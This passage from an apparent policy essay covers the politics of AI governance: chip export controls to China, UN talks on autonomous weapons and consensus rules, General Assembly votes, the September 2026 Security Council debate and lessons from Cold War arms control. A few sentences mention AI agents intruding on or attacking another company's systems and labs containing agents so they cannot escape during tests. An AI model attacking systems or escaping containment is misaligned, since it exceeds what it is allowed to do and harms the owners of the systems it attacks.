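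Some of this link may reflect existing intentions, because governments that want a bomb have an extra reason to ask for reactors. Fuhrmann also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons program less likely. Rebecca Gibbons argued in 2020 that the prospect of civilian help persuaded some states to join, because most major suppliers began requiring membership in nonproliferation agreements after India's test. Both could be right, since civilian help can make a bomb easier to build even if the conditions attached to it make building one less attractive.

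Sharing AI would often resemble what Kroenig calls sensitive nuclear assistance, because civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A hospital can use radioactive material that is useless for a bomb, but a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an air defense network.

The Soviet Union's nuclear help to China, a closer comparison for major powers, strengthened China but didn't keep the two countries on good terms. In 1957 Moscow promised China a sample atomic bomb, but it broke that promise in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960. China continued alone and tested a bomb in 1964. In 1969 the two countries fought on their border, and Soviet officials considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites.

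### Chips and models in late 2026

The United States has approved sales of some older AI hardware to China without asking for limits on Chinese AI in return. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, but not its more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips. Exporters could send China no more than half as many chips as they shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By the end of May 2026 Washington had approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional committee data cited in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

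Beijing wants Chinese companies to use domestic processors, so it did not welcome all the American-approved chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported in August that companies had to keep most of their approved chips outside the mainland.

The United States then tightened its export controls. On November 16 the Commerce Department required licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and restricted sales to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. A day later Nvidia said, without explanation, that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but both governments promised more cooperation on AI that week,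 according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

Trump has suggested that China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer chips have overtaken them, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. That would resemble the leader's half of Stafford and Trager's deal, which gives the laggard older technology and keeps the gap constant. But China has not agreed to give up anything in return, as the laggard would under that deal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. That would not reassure Chinese leaders who fear the American lead.

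Some Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the files produced by training, so anyone can run a copy. This lets American researchers study Chinese capabilities, but criminals can use the same files, and publication doesn't require any government to accept limits. The reported talks between the American and Chinese governments cover incident warnings and testing methods, but not joint training or access to each other's best models.

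Sharing safety methods would be easier than sharing capability. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic ways of keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure, despite their rivalry. American and Chinese laboratories could exchange methods for containing an AI agent during a test, which would make escapes less likely without revealing how to build a stronger model. But because this exchange would not help either country catch up, it would do almost nothing to reassure a government that feared falling behind.

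## What AI bodies achieve when major states disagree

Governments that want opposite things from AI can still belong to the same organization, but what they achieve there depends on who has to agree. If every member must consent, a text can be only as strong as the least willing member will accept. A majority can adopt a stronger text, but the countries it outvotes may ignore it.

### Who has to agree

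Suppose five states own 2,000 autonomous weapons and are negotiating a percentage cut. State E owns 1,000 and would accept a cut of at most 5 percent. Its rival, state D, owns 700 and would accept up to 20 percent. States A, B and C own 100 each and would accept 60 percent.

If five states negotiate arms cuts under a consensus rule, all five cut their arsenals by 5 percent, giving up 100 weapons in total. Under majority rule, the three small states, A, B and C, can pass a 60 percent cut, but the two rivals, D and E, ignore it. The small states give up 180 weapons and the rivals none. This removes more weapons than the consensus rule does, but a war between D and E is as likely as before.

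A club without E could agree to cut its members' weapons by 20 percent. That would remove 200 weapons, but 140 of them would be D's, so D would be weaker against E, which would have given up nothing. D would probably refuse to join. D and E could also make their own deal to cut 5 percent. That would remove only 85 weapons, the fewest of the four options, but it would limit both of the states that might fight a large war.

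Consensus also gets harder as membership grows. If each of 128 states had a 1 percent chance of blocking a text, independently of the others, the text would pass 28 percent of the time (0.99^128), compared with 98 percent if there were two states. In practice, small states rarely block an agreement alone, and the obstacle is usually a few states with a lot to lose.

A treaty among willing states can lose members when a rival outside it keeps the banned weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) notes that supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions negotiated those treaties through an independent process. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided that they might need landmines against Russia, which had never given them up, and in 2025 they began leaving the landmine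 treaty.

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine. Five days later the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 141 to 5 to deplore the invasion, but Russia kept fighting.

The veto can help prevent war. In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the UN Security Council, so it could not block a call to help South Korea against the North. By the end of that year, troops under the UN flag were fighting China. The United States would probably have fought in Korea anyway, but the episode shows that a body able to act against a major power's wishes can end up at war with one.

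### When keeping a treaty is easy

Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in 1993 that states keep most of their agreements. They thought violations usually came from unclear wording or a lack of money and skill, so advice and help would work better than punishment. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that governments choose which treaties to sign. If governments mostly sign treaties that require little of them, they will comply without any threat of punishment, and high compliance won't show whether treaties change what states do.

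The depth of an agreement is how far it moves a state from what it would have done without one. A deeper agreement usually makes cheating more tempting, so it needs a stronger penalty. In the earlier example of deterrence, a violator had an 18 percent chance of being caught, identified and punished. If the penalty is worth 10, the expected penalty is 1.8. Governments will keep a treaty that requires them to give up something worth 1, but they will break one that requires them to give up something worth 5 unless the penalty is raised to about 28. If they foresee this, they will sign only the first treaty, and an observer will record perfect compliance.

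SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement on offensive nuclear weapons, fits this argument fairly well. Signed in 1972, it froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based launchers in 1967 and had no plans to build more, so the freeze barely constrained it. The Soviet Union was still building and may have given up more. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides went on to add thousands of warheads.

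One reply to Downs and his colleagues is that shallow agreements can lead to deeper ones. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that required little beyond doing research and exchanging information. Two years later they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of ozone-destroying chemicals. Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) calls the protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. But the protocol also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them, so this deeper agreement supports Downs and his colleagues too.

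Researchers have also tried to measure whether signing a treaty changes a government's behavior. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for foreign trade were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein reexamined the question in 2005 and concluded that much of the difference came from which governments had signed. Her result weakens the case that treaties restrain states, but if only willing governments sign a treaty, a rival can still learn something about their intentions from it.

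The depth of an agreement is also an incomplete measure of its value for preventing war. A government that announces a missile launch a day early gives up very little and has little reason to cheat, but the notice may prevent a disastrous mistake. The argument of Downs and his colleagues applies fully to limits on AI development, where a successful cheater could gain a great deal, but much less to warnings and rules of conduct.

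### The talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts has met annually since 2017, and Chesterman says arguments over definitions have delayed its work. He also observes that the states most able to deploy such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even voluntary limits.

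At the convention's review conference in December 2021, most countries wanted to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for stopping them. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, which attracted little support. China had called for a ban on using these weapons, but not on developing or making them. The conference settled for ten days of talks in 2022 to consider proposals.

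UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement in 2026, and the review conference in Geneva that November was the last chance to meet his deadline. Before it opened, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press.

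Russia delayed the start of the talks by objecting on November 16 to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Without consensus the conference could not adopt an agenda, and the dispute forced it to cancel several formal meetings. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that campaigners thought Moscow wanted to avoid criticism over its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine.

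The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. China had abstained a month earlier when the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted by The Straits Times, describes China's policy as "carefully cultivated ambiguity." This ambiguity lets China avoid a commitment without being blamed for blocking one.

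After talks that ran past 4 a.m. on November 21, the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. It did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The government experts will recommend a legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. The procedural dispute kept the conference from reviewing how well countries were following the convention's existing rules.

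Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement," while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. The mandate is stronger than in 2021, as the conference has moved from ten days of considering proposals to two years of drafting a text. The Americans also accepted a much shorter schedule than they had proposed. So the least willing member does not always get exactly what it wants under consensus, perhaps because a government that blocks everything alone attracts criticism. But agreeing to draft a text is a small concession, because any party can still block the finished text in 2028.

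Countries that support a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the existing talks, as countries did for landmines. It might slow the spread of these weapons among smaller states and make their use look less acceptable. Unless the United States, Russia or China joined, it would do little to prevent a war between them.

### Votes at the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides questions about military AI by majority, so its votes show how many countries want limits and which major powers do not. Its resolutions on the subject are recommendations.

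| Vote | For, against, abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee, November 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | For or absent | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI, committee, November 2024 | 165, 2, 6 | For or absent | Against | For or absent |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Against | For or absent |
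| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Against | Not against |
| Scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | 117, 2, 2 | Against | For | For |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, October 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Russian text on civilian AI, committee, November 2026 | 79, 57, 42 | Probably against | For | For |

Support for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons has barely changed. The UN's First Committee approved the first with 164 votes in 2023 (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*) and the second with 161 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). The 2023 text mainly requested a report and governments' views, while the 2026 text called for negotiations on rules. The majority gave up little by supporting the stronger text, since most of those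 states have few such weapons.

The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports that only Russia and North Korea opposed a resolution on military AI in November 2024. A year later the United States joined them in opposing a new resolution, along with Israel and Burundi, although the new text only arranged informal discussions in Geneva. The main difference between the two votes was that Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president. An institution that depends on American support can therefore lose it after an election, even if it has made no new demands.

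Nine countries voted against the December 2025 resolution on nuclear command, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of them have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, so their votes are poor evidence that they want machines to launch missiles.

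The resolution demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons. The Biden–Xi promise of 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and did not mention abolishing them. A nuclear power could sincerely support the promise and still reject the resolution. The 118 votes in favor show that many other countries are worried, but the promise that the United States and China had already accepted had the best chance of affecting a crisis between them.

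#### A panel the United States opposed

Majority votes achieve more when a body can work without the countries that opposed it. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Associated Press quotes an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, as saying, "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate."

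The panel went to work anyway, and its members included two American and two Chinese experts. Before world leaders arrived in New York that September, it published an account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Such shared assessments could reduce honest disagreement between governments about what AI can do. But the panel cannot make a company or an army open its records, and a government that rejects its authority can dismiss its findings.

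Russia has shown that a major power may want more UN authority over civilian uses of AI and less over military ones. On November 24, 2026, a UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution supporting the scientific panel and the dialogue. According to the Russian site 72news, the resolution affirmed the UN's central role in global discussion of AI. The newspaper Kommersant reports that it left out military uses. Western states voted against it. CNews, relying on a Russian diplomat's account, attributes their opposition to passages on sharing technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolizing AI. The resolution passed with the support of 79 of the 178 countries that took part, because abstentions did not count. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

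A country behind in civilian AI has good reason to support rules on sharing, and the leader to oppose them. Russia's support for this text is compatible with its resistance to limits on weapons it may be using in Ukraine. This voting record fits well with Mearsheimer's claim that institutions reflect states' interests.

### The Security Council debate of September 2026

On September 23, 2026, France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened ministers to discuss AI and international security. The Council had met on AI in 2023 and 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The September meeting was its first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

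Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes proposals from four outside speakers. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for sharing threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for countries to test advanced models and verify one another's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face proposed requiring companies to share full records of their AI agents' actions.

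White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, representing the United States, rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence," according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He said the Council should not let dialogue drift toward global governance. The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he suggested international bodies should share good practices to help countries build their own abilities.

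China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation and accused certain major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" by monopolizing technology. Russia's deputy ambassador took a position closer to the American one. According to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, he wanted each country to decide its own controls and any dialogue to be inclusive, between governments and based on consensus. Requiring consensus would give Russia a veto in any new forum, as it already has in the Security Council.

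The UN meeting produced no agreement on AI, according to RMF24's Polish report *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. But within days the United States and China announced their own channel for reporting incidents, similar in substance to the reporting systems Bengio and Amodei had just asked for. Washington therefore objected less to exchanging warnings with Beijing than to doing so under an international body with authority over American AI.

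The debate did not create the channel, since American and Chinese officials were already discussing a notification system, but it may have made the channel easier for the two governments to defend. The debate was most clearly useful in letting governments without advanced AI question the companies and powers that have it. At the meeting, Britain promised to make AI central to its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. Britain hopes to work toward a single set of global principles, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The G20 also works by consensus, so its principles will probably be general.

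### When rivals did agree

The United States and the Soviet Union signed several important agreements while preparing for a possible war with each other. People who hope for an AI agreement often attribute these agreements to equal strength, a recent scare, easy verification or a narrow subject.

| Agreement | Were the two sides about equal? | Was there a recent scare? | Could a rival see breaches from outside? |
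|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | No, the United States was well ahead | The Cuban missile crisis | Mostly |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The Soviet Union was catching up | China's first nuclear test, in 1964 | Partly, and inspectors checked other members |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | None comparable to Cuba | Yes, with satellites |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | No, the Soviet Union had more of these missiles | The nuclear tensions of 1983 | Only partly, so the treaty added inspectors |
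| New START, 2010 | Yes | No | Mostly, with inspections as well |

The United States and the Soviet Union did not need equal arsenals to agree on arms control. Equality helped them reach SALT I in 1972, because Moscow would have found it hard to accept a freeze while it was far behind. But under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The INF Treaty also went much further than SALT I, since both sides gave up new weapons they had recently paid to build. It followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power, and a more suspicious Soviet leader might have refused it.

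The best evidence on verification comes from the nuclear test ban. In 1963 President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. Negotiators then excluded underground tests from the ban and finished the treaty in less than two weeks. The same leaders had sought both bans, under the same balance of power and soon after the Cuban missile crisis, and the ban they agreed on needed no inspectors.

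Verification also affected how much the treaty constrained the two governments. They moved their tests underground and went on improving their weapons. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did much less to slow the arms race.

Each of these agreements covered a narrow subject, such as one kind of test or one class of missile. Narrowness alone cannot explain their success, because narrow agreements have failed too. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a successor to the 1972 freeze that had similar subject matter and methods of verification. The US Senate never approved it, largely because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

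The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a special case because the superpowers mainly agreed on limits for other countries, which they both strongly wanted and which required them to give up little. A similar AI agreement, in which the United States and China tried to keep advanced systems from everyone else, would probably be easier to reach than one that limited their own. It could keep a third country from starting a crisis, but it would not change the rivalry between the two.

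### How the arms treaties came apart

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 because it wanted defenses against missiles from countries such as North Korea. The 1987 U.S.-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019 after a long dispute over a Russian missile. American officials also complained that China, which the treaty did not bind, had built a large force of such missiles. Any agreement among a few states carries this risk, because its limits can become less attractive to members as an outside power grows.

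New START instead expired in February 2026. Its text allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. After that, the treaty would end if they did nothing, whereas a president had to withdraw openly to end the ABM Treaty. The ABM Treaty and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no expiry date, and they lasted about 30 and 31 years. The 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons and New START had expiry dates, and each lasted about 15 years. Four treaties are too few to prove that open-ended agreements last longer, and governments may choose short terms when they trust each other less. But an AI channel that continues until somebody cancels it would be more likely to survive a year of bad relations than one that needs renewal.

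Making arms control agreements legally binding has mattered less than diplomats often suppose. The United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to the limits in SALT II until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986, although the treaty never took effect. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 even though that treaty was binding. A voluntary version of the 2028 text on autonomous weapons might restrain the United States, Russia and China for years if they accepted its substance. Otherwise, they could easily leave even a binding version, just as they have rejected court rulings that went against them.

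A treaty can survive a failed meeting of its members. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. The treaty stayed in force because its members had extended it indefinitely in 1995. In October 2026, a UN committee passed a Japanese resolution that mentioned the failed conference and called on nuclear powers to fulfill their duty to negotiate disarmament. According to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 150 countries supported it. Russia and China voted against it, and the United States abstained.

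These endings support the realist argument, since the treaties lasted as long as both powers saw some benefit in them. But neither side left the ABM Treaty in the early 1980s, when relations were very bad. A government that wants to leave a treaty has to announce its withdrawal, give months of notice and explain itself to its allies. That can delay a decision until tensions ease or a new leader takes office, though it will not stop a government that is determined to leave.

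### How AI compares

The United States believes it leads in AI and says it intends to stay ahead, so it currently has little interest in a freeze. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and the 1987 INF Treaty suggest that rivals can reach an agreement even when one is ahead, but the leader would have to worry about something besides losing its lead.

A scare could create that worry. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, since the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second. The intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026 were a far smaller crisis, and the incident channel that followed was a small step. Waiting for a larger crisis to produce a stronger agreement would be reckless, because governments founded the League and the UN only after the kind of war that such bodies were supposed to prevent.

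Many countries could sign Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons, because it is narrow and most governments have already renounced such weapons by treaty. But the ban would be shallow by the standard of Downs and his colleagues. It would also be very hard to verify, because a small team could do the work on a few computers. An agreement to give advance notice of large exercises with autonomous ships and aircraft would be just as narrow but much easier to verify.

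The United States and China could agree on such notices without including Russia or waiting for the 128 parties in Geneva to finish their draft. Other governments could then adopt the same format, as countries outside the original talks later joined the test ban. Russia would be the most important addition because it can fight a large war with the same kinds of autonomous weapons, but it rejects new limits on military AI and has far less civilian AI to offer in exchange for other countries' restraint.
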